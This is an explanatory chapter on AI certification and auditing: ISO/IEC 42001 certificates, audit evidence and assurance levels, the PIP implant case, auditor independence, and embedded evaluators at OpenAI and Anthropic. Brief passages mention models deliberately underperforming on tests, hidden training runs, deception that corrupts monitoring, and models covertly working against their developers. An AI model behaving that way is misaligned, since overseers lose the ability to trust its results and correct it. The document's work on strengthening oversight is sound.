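The categories add up to 518, which leaves three devices unaccounted for. Only 22 of the 148 prospective tests were randomised controlled trials. Chouffani El Fassi said that many of the devices without such data "legally did not need" it. Their makers had met the stated requirement, which was to match an earlier device. If that device had been cleared the same way, a whole line of products could conform without anyone having tested them on patients. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI tools for heart scans, points out that clearance certifies equivalence to an earlier device, not clinical benefit.

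Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for registered trials of every AI device authorised up to December 2025. They found 34 devices with a registered trial, and for three of those the main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The paper's title slightly overstates this finding. The researchers found the trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed others.

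Regulators may also hold unpublished evidence. EU law now requires clinical evidence before a medical AI product gets its CE marking, but as Antonissen and colleagues note, the public cannot see it. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a lack of published evidence doesn't necessarily mean poor oversight, because some of the FDA's monitoring of devices is not public.

This is a fair reply, and it means the 64 products without papers can't be assumed to lack evidence. The reply is weaker for class I products, because no notified body had to look at their validation results. It also doesn't help a hospital that wants to judge a product for itself. At least 17 of the 64 products were class IIa, even if the rest included every product in class I and every product of unknown class. A notified body had examined those 17, but a radiologist thinking of buying one could not read the assessment and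 had to trust it.

The company in the invented claim has a weaker case than the makers of those scanners' software, since no EU procedure exists that could make its safety framework "conformity-assessed". If it means that it assessed one of its products ahead of the deadline, it could write this:

> In October 2026 our own staff assessed version 3 of our hiring tool against the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which do not apply until December 2027. We chose the tests and the pass marks, and concluded that the tool met the requirements. No notified body or other outsider checked our work. The assessment did not cover our general-purpose model or our safety framework.

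## Certification: what a certificate covers

A company can declare that its own hiring tool meets the requirements, but only a third party can certify it. Certification is valuable only if the third party is competent and honest, and only for what the certificate covers, which may be less than a reader expects.

### From the standard to the accreditation body

A standards body writes the requirements. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote ISO/IEC 42001, for example, but neither certifies anyone. A certifier, usually a commercial firm, examines an applicant against the standard and issues the certificate. An accreditation body examines the certifier and formally recognises it as competent and impartial for that kind of work. Many countries have a national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. These bodies evaluate one another and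 sign international agreements to recognise the results.

Certifiers have to meet standards of their own. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to anyone who certifies any kind of management system. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for those who certify AI management systems (ISO, 2025).

*Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* is a checklist that India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies (NABCB) uses to review certifiers that want accreditation. The certifier notes which of its procedures meets each clause of the two standards, and the board's assessors mark each entry "yes" or "no". Accreditation is therefore evidence about how a certifier works in general, not a separate assessment of any of its clients.

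A firm without accreditation can often still issue a certificate, which may look much the same as one from an accredited firm. Accreditation is specific to a task, so a certifier accredited for information security is not automatically accredited for AI. Anyone who plans to rely on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should check with the accreditation body that the certifier is accredited for that standard.

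### Management systems, products and people

Certifiers issue certificates for very different things:

| Certificate for | What the certifier examines | AI example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A management system | How an organisation sets policies, assigns duties, handles risks and corrects mistakes | A developer's process for deciding whether to release a model | Whether any particular model is safe |
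| A product | The product itself, often by testing samples and inspecting production | A camera that must detect people in poor light | How later versions or other uses perform |
| A person | Someone's knowledge and skill, usually by examination | A specialist in auditing AI systems | Whether that person does good work for a given client |

A company with a certified management system may not advertise its products as certified. An advertisement for an "ISO/IEC 42001 certified chatbot", for example, would break the rules even if the company's certificate were genuine. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, as NABCB reproduces it, the company may not put the certifier's mark on a product or its packaging, or use the mark in any other way that could suggest the product conforms. It may state in accompanying material that its management system is certified, provided it names the standard and the certifier.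 If a company misuses its certificate, the certifier must act, and can withdraw it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), sets requirements for any organisation that provides or uses AI. The organisation must determine its role, decide which activities its management system will cover, and identify who has an interest in them. Senior managers must adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities. The organisation must then assess the risks of its AI, decide how to treat them, and consider how its AI systems could affect people and society. It must also monitor the results, audit itself and correct failures.

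Much of this work produces documents. SIS Certifications' *Documentation required for ISO/IEC 42001:2023 certifications* (2024), a certifier's list for applicants, begins with a manual for the management system and also includes a list of interested parties and their needs and expectations, and a statement of commitment from top management.

An annex to the standard lists 38 controls for managing risk. ISO Quality Services' *ISO 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* explains that an organisation must consider all 38 but does not have to apply them all. The organisation records its choices in a statement of applicability, with its reasons for leaving any out. Two companies with the same certificate may therefore have quite different controls.

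The organisation also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. Suppose a developer decides that its filter must block at least 60% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and the filter blocks 62%. An auditor can ask how the developer arrived at 60% and whether its risk assessment supports that figure. But if the developer can justify the number and has followed its own process, the standard doesn't require the filter to block a higher percentage.

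### How a certification audit proceeds

The applicant proposes a scope and discloses any consultants who helped build its management system. In stage 1 of the audit, the certifier studies the documents to understand the system's design and judge whether the applicant is ready. In stage 2, auditors interview staff, observe processes and read records to find out whether the system works in practice and whether the applicant keeps to its own policies, objectives and procedures.

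Auditors work from samples, and NABCB's checklist requires them to tell the client that sampling makes their findings uncertain. Suppose a developer has records of 400 model updates and skipped a required test for 20 of them. An auditor who picks 20 records at random has about a 35% chance of finding none of the skipped tests.

If auditors find that the applicant does not meet a requirement, they record a nonconformity. If it is major, the certifier must verify the correction before granting the certificate. If it is minor, the certifier only has to accept the applicant's plan to correct it, so a newly certified company may still have minor nonconformities to fix. People who did not carry out the audit decide whether to grant the certificate.

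A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier returns for a surveillance audit within 12 months of its decision and again the following year, then carries out a fuller audit before renewal. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the client must report changes between audits that could affect its ability to meet the standard it is certified against, such as a new owner or a major change to its processes. The examples given do not include a new AI model, and a developer could release several between audits.

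A client can also withhold material it considers confidential or sensitive, which may include source code and raw data. The certifier must then decide whether it can audit the system adequately without that material, and if it cannot, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. A client may therefore receive a certificate even though no auditor has seen its code.

### The auditors' qualifications and limits

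ISO/IEC 42006 requires each auditor to have at least four years' experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year's experience related to AI systems, which may be part of the four. Auditors also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems. Team leaders normally need experience of ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for up to two years after the year the standard was published, they may count three information-security audits instead.

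These requirements are sensible for someone who checks an organisation's procedures, but a year of experience with AI would be little preparation for judging whether a frontier model could help to make a weapon. The audit team as a whole must understand the technical fields the audit covers. It can bring in technical experts, but they are not allowed to act as auditors.

IEC (2025) describes the certification of AI management systems as third-party conformity assessment and sets strict rules on independence. A certifier may not also advise the client on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management. It may not conduct the client's internal audits, even under another name, or outsource the certification audit, but the client still pays it.

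ISO/IEC 42001 auditors check more than whether documents exist. They must determine whether the management system is effective and whether the client has identified the controls it needs and achieved its objectives for the system. A certificate from a competent certifier is therefore decent evidence that a company has working procedures for handling AI risks within the certificate's scope.

A certificate is still not a finding that a model is safe. The audit rules do not require anyone to attack the model or measure its dangerous capabilities, and the company chooses much of what its system must achieve. NABCB's checklist also includes a note that a certification audit of a management system "is not a legal compliance audit". The insurance that certifiers must carry concerns failures to meet organisational obligations and is expressly not product liability insurance.

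### Reading a real certificate

In April 2026 the certifier LL-C (2026) issued an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to Auditdata, a company in Copenhagen. Its main parts show how much a reader can learn from a single page:

| Part | On Auditdata's certificate | What a reader should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The company's AI management system | It is not a model or a product |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The standard has no pass mark for a model's safety |
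| Scope | The use of AI in software development, operation, product improvement, consulting and internal processes | These are ways in which Auditdata uses AI |
| Statement of applicability | Version 02, dated 12 March 2026 | The choice of controls is in a separate document |
| Dates | Last on-site audit on 2 April 2026, decision on 9 April, expiry on 8 April 2029 | The auditors cannot have seen later changes |
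| Surveillance | First audit due by 9 April 2027 | After that date, a reader should check that it took place |

Auditdata's certificate doesn't label the company an AI user, but the word "use" in its scope suggests that this is its role. Auditors have to identify the client's role. ISOQAR's *ISO 42001 2023 Customer Guidance* (2025) distinguishes between AI providers, developers and users, and one of ISOQAR's sample scopes describes the client as "acting as an AI User".

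The phrase "continual improvement of products" describes something Auditdata's staff do with the help of AI, though a hurried reader could easily think it means that LL-C certified the products. If the company also sold a product containing AI, this wording would not clearly cover how the company designed and tested that AI. A customer would need to ask about this, and should also request the statement of applicability.

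The scope matters all the more because another sentence on the certificate, that the company operates in compliance with the standard, sounds much broader when read alone. The certificate also includes a statement, required by ISO/IEC 42006, that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

A company that mainly uses AI in its own work should have a scope that describes that work, so this is not a criticism of Auditdata. The certifier must also make sure that the scope includes every significant process and risk relevant to the AI system. But a reader cannot check this from the certificate, which does not show what the auditors sampled, how long they spent or which faults they found. The certifier must at least confirm the certificate's current status and scope if asked.

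### The PIP breast implants

In 2010 French authorities found that Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, had made breast implants with industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards. Many thousands of women had received PIP's implants.

EU law required a notified body to take part in the conformity assessment of these implants, and PIP had appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. The procedure required the notified body to audit the manufacturer's quality system and examine a dossier on the product's design. A reliable system, applied to an approved design, was expected to produce implants that met the requirements.

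TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). It never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. PIP's documents could therefore describe an approved silicone while the factory used another.

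Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the deception if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. Two German courts rejected her claim. The appeal court held that regular announced visits were enough if nobody had reason to suspect the manufacturer. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the law required of a notified body.

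In Case C-219/15, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check business records. They did have a duty to be alert, and if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. They had legal power to demand information, visit without warning and order tests.

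The judges also held that the purpose of involving notified bodies is to protect patients, but they left national law to decide when a patient could claim compensation from one. National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies* reports that a French court in Toulon had already found TÜV Rheinland liable in 2013, whether or not PIP had systematically deceived it, while German courts had rejected liability up to that point.

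The ruling is a reasonable reading of the law, which said that notified bodies "may" make unannounced visits. But the arrangement was a weak way to catch fraud, because a notified body had to look closely only once it had evidence of a problem, and looking closely was one of the most likely ways to find that evidence. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices, which replaced the old rules, requires unannounced audits at least once every five years.

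AI certifiers could miss a difference between a developer's documents and its product. They agree audit dates with the client, although they can visit unannounced to investigate a complaint. If the documents described a strong filter and the product used a weaker one, an auditor might notice the difference in the records. But the audit methods that ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires are interviews, observation and document review, so an auditor could follow the rules without sending the product any harmful requests.

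### Whether certified organisations perform better

PIP is a single case of fraud. Studies of larger groups give mixed results, partly because certification schemes differ in how much they check.

Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, compared websites that held a privacy seal with websites that did not, using separate data on whether sites were safe. On average, the sites with the seal were less trustworthy. This comparison does not show that getting a seal makes a site worse. Edelman's explanation was that untrustworthy sites had more reason to seek a seal, and that the certifier did too little to keep them out.

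Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Out of 1,000 websites, 100 are dishonest. A tenth of the honest sites apply for a seal, but 40% of the dishonest ones do, because they need it more:

| Certifier's policy | Dishonest share of sites with a seal | Dishonest share of sites without one |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every applicant | 40 of 130 (31%) | 60 of 870 (7%) |
| Rejects 90% of dishonest applicants and no honest ones | 4 of 94 (4%) | 96 of 906 (11%) |

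The applicants are the same in both rows, but a careless certifier turns the seal from a good sign into a warning sign.

Thorough checks take time, which gives clients a reason to prefer faster ones. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the American startup Delve promised to use AI agents to get companies through compliance certification in days instead of weeks or months. Its software collected evidence and wrote reports, and one of its founders claimed more than 1,000 customers in January 2026. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator dropped the company after anonymous accusations circulated on Substack. Because these are only accusations, they do not establish that any customer held an unearned certificate.

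Research on ISO's older management standards is more encouraging. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied American industrial facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act. Facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. The researchers controlled for each facility's earlier emissions and legal record, and tried to correct for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.

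*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched Californian companies that had adopted ISO 9001, the quality management standard, with similar companies that had not. The adopters were more likely to stay in business, and their sales, employment and pay grew faster. The results on workplace injuries were less clear.

Matching makes these comparisons fairer, but it adjusts only for differences the researchers could measure. A company with capable, ambitious managers may seek certification and also grow faster, even if the standard contributes nothing. A company may also adopt ISO 9001 because a large customer has demanded it, in which case that customer's orders could explain the growth. Randomly choosing which willing companies get certified first would largely solve this problem but would be difficult to arrange.

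Potoski and Prakash measured pollution, which ISO 14001 is supposed to help control. Staying in business is a less direct sign of good quality management. For ISO/IEC 42001, a similarly direct measure would be the number and severity of AI incidents. The standard dates only from December 2023, and nobody appears to have published a comparable study of it. The older research makes it plausible that certification somewhat reduces ordinary, frequent problems. It offers much less support for claims about rare catastrophes, which none of these studies measured.

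The company in the invented claim cannot accurately describe its safety framework as "ISO/IEC 42001 certified", because a certifier certifies the management system. If the framework is one of the company's policies within the scope, auditors may have checked whether staff follow parts of it, and the company can report that separately. For the certificate itself, it could write this:

> In April 2026 an accredited certifier, named on our website, certified that the management system we use to develop and run our customer-service assistant meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate expires in April 2029 and depends on yearly surveillance audits. It does not cover our research models. The auditors interviewed staff and sampled our records, but did not test whether the assistant or its underlying model is safe.

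## Audit: how much evidence supports an auditor's opinion

A certification audit checks a management system against a published standard. According to Brundage and colleagues, there are not yet agreed criteria detailed enough for auditing a frontier AI company. So when a company calls its framework "audited", outsiders may have spent months with its internal records or three weeks sending prompts to one model.

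### Tests, red-team exercises, reviews and audits

An audit leads to a stated conclusion against criteria. It may include other kinds of assessment, which companies sometimes call audits too. Suppose a company's framework requires its filter to block 95% of requests for help with a cyberattack, and requires the head of safety to approve every release:

| Activity | What the outsider does | What the outsider can report |
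|---|---|---|
| Test | Sends a fixed set of requests and counts the refusals | The filter blocked 96% of them |
| Red-team exercise | Tries to get past the filter by any method | Which methods worked, and how hard they were to find |
| Review of a report | Reads the company's argument that the filter is good enough | Whether the argument is convincing |
| Audit | Checks the filter, the approval records and the product, and interviews staff | Whether the company met both requirements |

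Accountants use "review" in a narrower sense, to mean an engagement that is less extensive than an audit and consists mainly of questioning managers and analysing the figures.

### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, requires financial auditors to obtain evidence that is sufficient and appropriate. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, and appropriate if it is reliable and relevant to the question.

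Suppose the company released 12 models last year, and an auditor wants to know whether the head of safety approved each one beforehand. The auditor could ask her, but she might have forgotten one and say yes in good faith. Twelve signed forms would be better evidence, though somebody could have signed them after the releases. Better still, the auditor could extract the timestamped approvals from the company's release software and compare them with the dates customers got access.

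Auditors need more evidence where a serious error is more likely, and they can manage with less if its quality is high. One genuine approval is reliable evidence, but it isn't enough to show that someone approved all 12 releases. A large amount of poor evidence doesn't make up for its faults, so 12 backdated forms would still be unreliable. Evidence also has to be relevant. Ten thousand test prompts could be excellent evidence about the filter, but they wouldn't show whether anyone approved the releases.

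AI companies produce so many records that analysing them reliably can be harder than collecting them. In August 2026, researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, reported on a security incident at OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that they had six days on site and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. The researchers acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

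### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor also has to decide how much confidence the opinion should carry. ISAE 3000, the same board's standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial statements, allows two levels. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute. The auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and can then give a positive opinion:

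> In our opinion, the company followed its release procedure in all material respects during 2025.

("Material" means significant enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the opinion.) Limited assurance takes less work and permits only a negative form of words:

> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the company did not follow its release procedure in all material respects during 2025.

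Readers can easily overrate the second statement, because an auditor who examines less will usually find fewer problems. The auditor must therefore explain that the work was less extensive and the assurance substantially lower. A summary that says only "auditors found no problems" omits this explanation, which is the most important part.

Even reasonable assurance is weaker than many people think. Brundage and colleagues describe a persistent "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors see their task as more modest.

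### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI. They estimate that the two highest levels together would cost several million dollars a year, but they describe all their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. API access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, and a little non-public information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out, practice that differs from the documents, undisclosed systems, concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
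| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Partial access to the workings of key models, plus logs, decision records and staff interviews | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years. Full access to all models and the authority to examine any decision | Most concealment, and undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties | Several million dollars a year |
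| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

(An API is an interface through which outside software sends requests to a model.)

The biggest change comes between AAL-2 and AAL-3. At the two lower levels, the auditor looks mainly for mistakes and assumes the company is not actively lying. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, but still assumes the areas examined are typical of the rest. AAL-4 is meant for parties with no reason to trust each other, such as the United States and China if they agreed on common safety standards.

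Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They concede that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. Several of the paper's writers work for organisations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they may benefit from demand for such work. But the paper's estimates of what an audit can miss do not present that work favourably.

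In January 2026 they judged that AAL-1 was already achievable and that AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in protecting confidential information and standardising their methods. They thought, with much less confidence, that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027.

Nobody appears to have published an updated rating. Some recent work has features of AAL-2, such as METR's study of research and development at Anthropic, which used about 11 weeks of access to internal data. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let six people from Apollo Research work inside the company for four months. They will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. Both projects address narrow questions, whereas AAL-2 also includes wider company practices and interviews with safety,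 security, policy and product staff. As of late November 2026, parts of an AAL-2 audit have proved practical, but no developer seems to have had a complete one.

### Abstraction errors

An auditor can be right about everything in the sample and still give readers the wrong idea of the company. This abstraction error, mistaking a part for the whole, can come from an unexamined system, a later change to a filter, or an agent built on a model that seemed harmless in a chat window. Brundage and colleagues also describe a security example, in which a company protects its public product well but stores the model's weights carelessly. A thief could then run the model without any of the filters the auditor tested.

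To avoid these errors, the paper recommends examining the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. Examining the hardware can reveal systems that nobody mentioned to the auditor. If a company can explain only 70% of the computing power it used last year, it might have used the rest on wasted experiments or to train a model the auditor doesn't know about.

Auditors also need to re-examine some things more often than others. A company's governance may change slowly enough to examine once a year, but each new release needs its own examination, and filters that change every week need automatic monitoring. Ideally, each opinion would list the conditions it depends on and expire when one of them no longer holds.

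A narrow audit can still be useful. A hospital that buys one AI product may reasonably care more about that product than about the developer's research models. The auditor has to state the scope clearly enough that nobody thinks the audit covered the whole company.

### What three weeks of API access supports

Imagine that an auditor spends three weeks testing version 5 of a model through an API. The team gives it 400 cyberattack tasks with the filters on and off, and reads the company's description of its safeguards. The model completes a few easy tasks but none of the hard ones. The auditor could properly write this, which closely follows an example in Brundage and colleagues:

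> In three weeks of testing through an API, we found no evidence that version 5 can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

The company would probably prefer this:

> Independent auditors confirmed that we manage the risk of cyberattacks effectively.

To support the stronger opinion, the auditor would have to settle several further questions:

| Open question | Evidence the auditor would need |
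|---|---|
| Could the model do more if somebody drew out its abilities better? | Longer testing by specialists, further training of the model on such tasks, and checks for deliberate underperformance |
| Do customers use the version the auditor tested? | A technical comparison of the tested model with the one in the product |
| Does the company have a more dangerous model? | A full list of models, checked against records of computing power |
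| Would managers delay a release after a bad result? | Records of past decisions, and interviews with the people involved |
| Could somebody steal the model? | Security tests of the systems that store it |

Only the first two questions are about version 5 itself, and three weeks may not be enough time to answer even those. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results mean much outside the settings in which researchers tested a model.

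An auditor needs far less evidence to conclude that a model has a dangerous ability than to conclude that it lacks one. If the team had got version 5 to produce even one verified working attack on a well-defended network, that would have shown that it had the ability. A short audit is therefore much better at finding a danger than at ruling one out.

An AAL-2 auditor with several months could go further. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor repeats the company's own capability tests and confirms that the company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. These checks support a much stronger opinion, though still only about that deployment.

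### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Auditors may collect good evidence and still be reluctant to report what it shows, usually because of money. Most are paid by the company they examine, and even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, they may hope to be hired again next year. AI evaluators also need the company's goodwill to get access to its models.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that lead auditors hold no shares in the company, that people who move between auditors and developers wait before working on matters involving their former employer, and that firms keep audits strictly separate from consulting. They also want auditors to avoid depending heavily on one client. In other fields, a common warning level is when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees.

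That would be hard to achieve in frontier AI. A firm that audited only frontier AI companies would need at least seven clients of equal size to keep each below 15%, and ten to keep each at 10%. Only twelve companies had published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues scored them. An auditor could take on other work to become less dependent on these clients, but few people have the necessary expertise, and many of those who do own shares in AI companies.

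Anthropic's first embedded evaluator illustrates the difficulty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, and will pay it directly. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. The two companies already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. An outsider has less reason to rely on a favourable finding from Accenture than on the same finding from an assessor with no business to lose, though Accenture may do the job honestly. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

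One remedy is to stop companies from paying assessors directly. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million, so even $10 million would cover about ten. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would rotate between companies. Companies would have to agree to give up their choice of assessor, which they have little reason to do unless a law or their insurers require it.

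### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence that such changes can work comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Certain polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid these auditors themselves.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator. Some plants, selected at random, no longer picked their own auditors, while the rest stayed under the old arrangement. Auditors for the selected plants were assigned at random and paid from a central pool, and other technicians repeated some of their measurements to check them.

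Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Under the new arrangement, they reported more truthfully and falsely reported far fewer plants as compliant. Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution.

This evidence is unusually strong because the experiment assigned plants at random and measured pollution as well as honesty. But it changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that central payment alone would have been enough.

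The Gujarat reform would also be harder to copy in AI. A second technician can check a chimney reading by taking another, but two competent AI auditors might honestly disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, which makes it difficult to identify an auditor who is too lenient. Gujarat's plants were also subject to a regulator with powers over them, while many AI assessments are voluntary. The experiment gives more support to reforming audits of measurable facts, such as whether a company ran a required test, than to reforming broad judgements of safety.

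### For and against a market of auditors

Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wants a market of government-licensed private auditors. *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, by Keller Scholl, describes and criticises the plan. The government would set outcome-based safety standards and license independent verification organisations. A developer could choose to be certified by one of these organisations and would get partial protection from lawsuits in return. An organisation that failed to uphold the standards could lose its licence.

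Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that this would separate technical facts from political choices. Elected officials would decide how much safety the public should have, and specialists would work out whether a company had provided it. Competition would also encourage specialists to find better ways to measure safety.

Brundage and colleagues make a related case for private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep pace with new models, and because private auditing avoids giving one institution all the power over AI oversight. They would add a public-interest body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created after the accounting fraud at Enron.

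Scholl thinks the incentives would defeat the plan. His main comparison is with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank refused a top rating by one agency could go to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government approval, as Fathom's auditors would, but being strict would have lost them business immediately. The penalties for bad ratings were years away and never large enough to threaten the agencies' survival.

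Scholl expects AI auditors to compete on speed and price while enforcing only the minimum the government accepts. In many industries, buyers would resist this because they want safe products. But the buyer of an AI system may lose nothing if it harms somebody else, and so may prefer the developer with the least demanding auditor. Assigning auditors at random would prevent companies from shopping around, but Scholl argues it would also remove the competition that was supposed to improve the science.

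Scholl's argument is strong against any scheme in which developers choose their own auditors, but weaker against private auditing in general. A licensing body could assign auditors randomly and still give more work to those whose findings held up when somebody repeated the tests, so that firms competed on accuracy. The Gujarat experiment suggests that private auditors can become more honest when their clients no longer control their income. He also doesn't propose an alternative, and a government agency would need many of the same scarce experts.

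His point about delay is the hardest to answer. If the danger is a rare catastrophe, an auditor's leniency might go unnoticed for years, and losing the licence afterwards would do little to make up for the harm.

### What new laws and pledges ask auditors to conclude

An auditor can ask whether a company follows its own policy (adherence) or whether the policy is good enough (adequacy). Anthropic's yearly procedural review covers adherence only. The newer instruments vary:

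| Instrument | What it provides for | Adherence or adequacy? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly independent audit of each frontier developer | Mainly adherence, as far as its supporters' summary shows |
| California SB 813 | Working groups to set standards and procedures for verification organisations | Depends on the standards |
| California AB 1405 | A state register of AI auditors, and a ban on unregistered ones | Neither, because it regulates who may audit |
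| White House accord, September 2026 | An outside auditor or evaluator to assess safety controls | Partly adequacy, but without a stated standard |
| Anthropic's embedding pledge | Outsiders with access like that of its own risk staff | Could cover both |
| OpenAI's November 2026 agreements | Four assessors with separate assignments | Adequacy of particular tests and safeguards |

The summaries of the state laws come from Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The Coalition campaigns for such laws and advised on several of them. It says auditors verify that a company follows state law on safety protocols. Illinois requires developers to implement a framework as well as publish it, so the audit should include checking whether they follow it. The Coalition mentions no duty to judge whether the framework is strong enough. Illinois still goes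 further than California's SB 53, which requires companies to follow their own frameworks, because it also requires an outside audit every year.

California has addressed auditors first. Its governor has also asked a group of experts to recommend whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit and require developers to embed evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The group was due to report in November 2026. Until the state settles those standards, readers who see "conducted by a registered auditor" will learn about the auditor's status but much less about the audit.

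Under the White House accord, which is voluntary, developers promised to bring in outsiders to assess whether their safety controls work. That is closer to adequacy than a check of paperwork. But as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*, the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One developer could hire specialists for a year and another could commission a brief report from a friendly consultant, and both would have kept the promise. (Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would benefit from stricter rules on who can provide it.)

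### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed evaluators, mainly as a way to verify whether developers were slowing down. Krywko reports that Amodei said the evaluators could publish their findings, and that Anthropic could redact secrets but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day.

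Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none if nobody will explain them. He also worried that evaluators who were given a desk and invited to Friday drinks would become friends with the staff and find it hard to criticise them. Evaluators have to be close enough to the staff to learn how the company works, but that closeness may make them more lenient. Rotating the evaluators, as Koivula and Tlaie suggest, might help, though each rotation would lose some knowledge.

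OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the assignments:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.
- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
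- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it discovers.

As ITPro describes them, none of these assignments is to check whether OpenAI follows its Preparedness Framework, so good results from all four would not justify saying that outsiders had audited the framework.

The terms also limit what the assessors can establish. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can often approve the teams' members and choose which staff they speak to. OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property. It acknowledged that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and considers the projects valuable, but argues that the arrangements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

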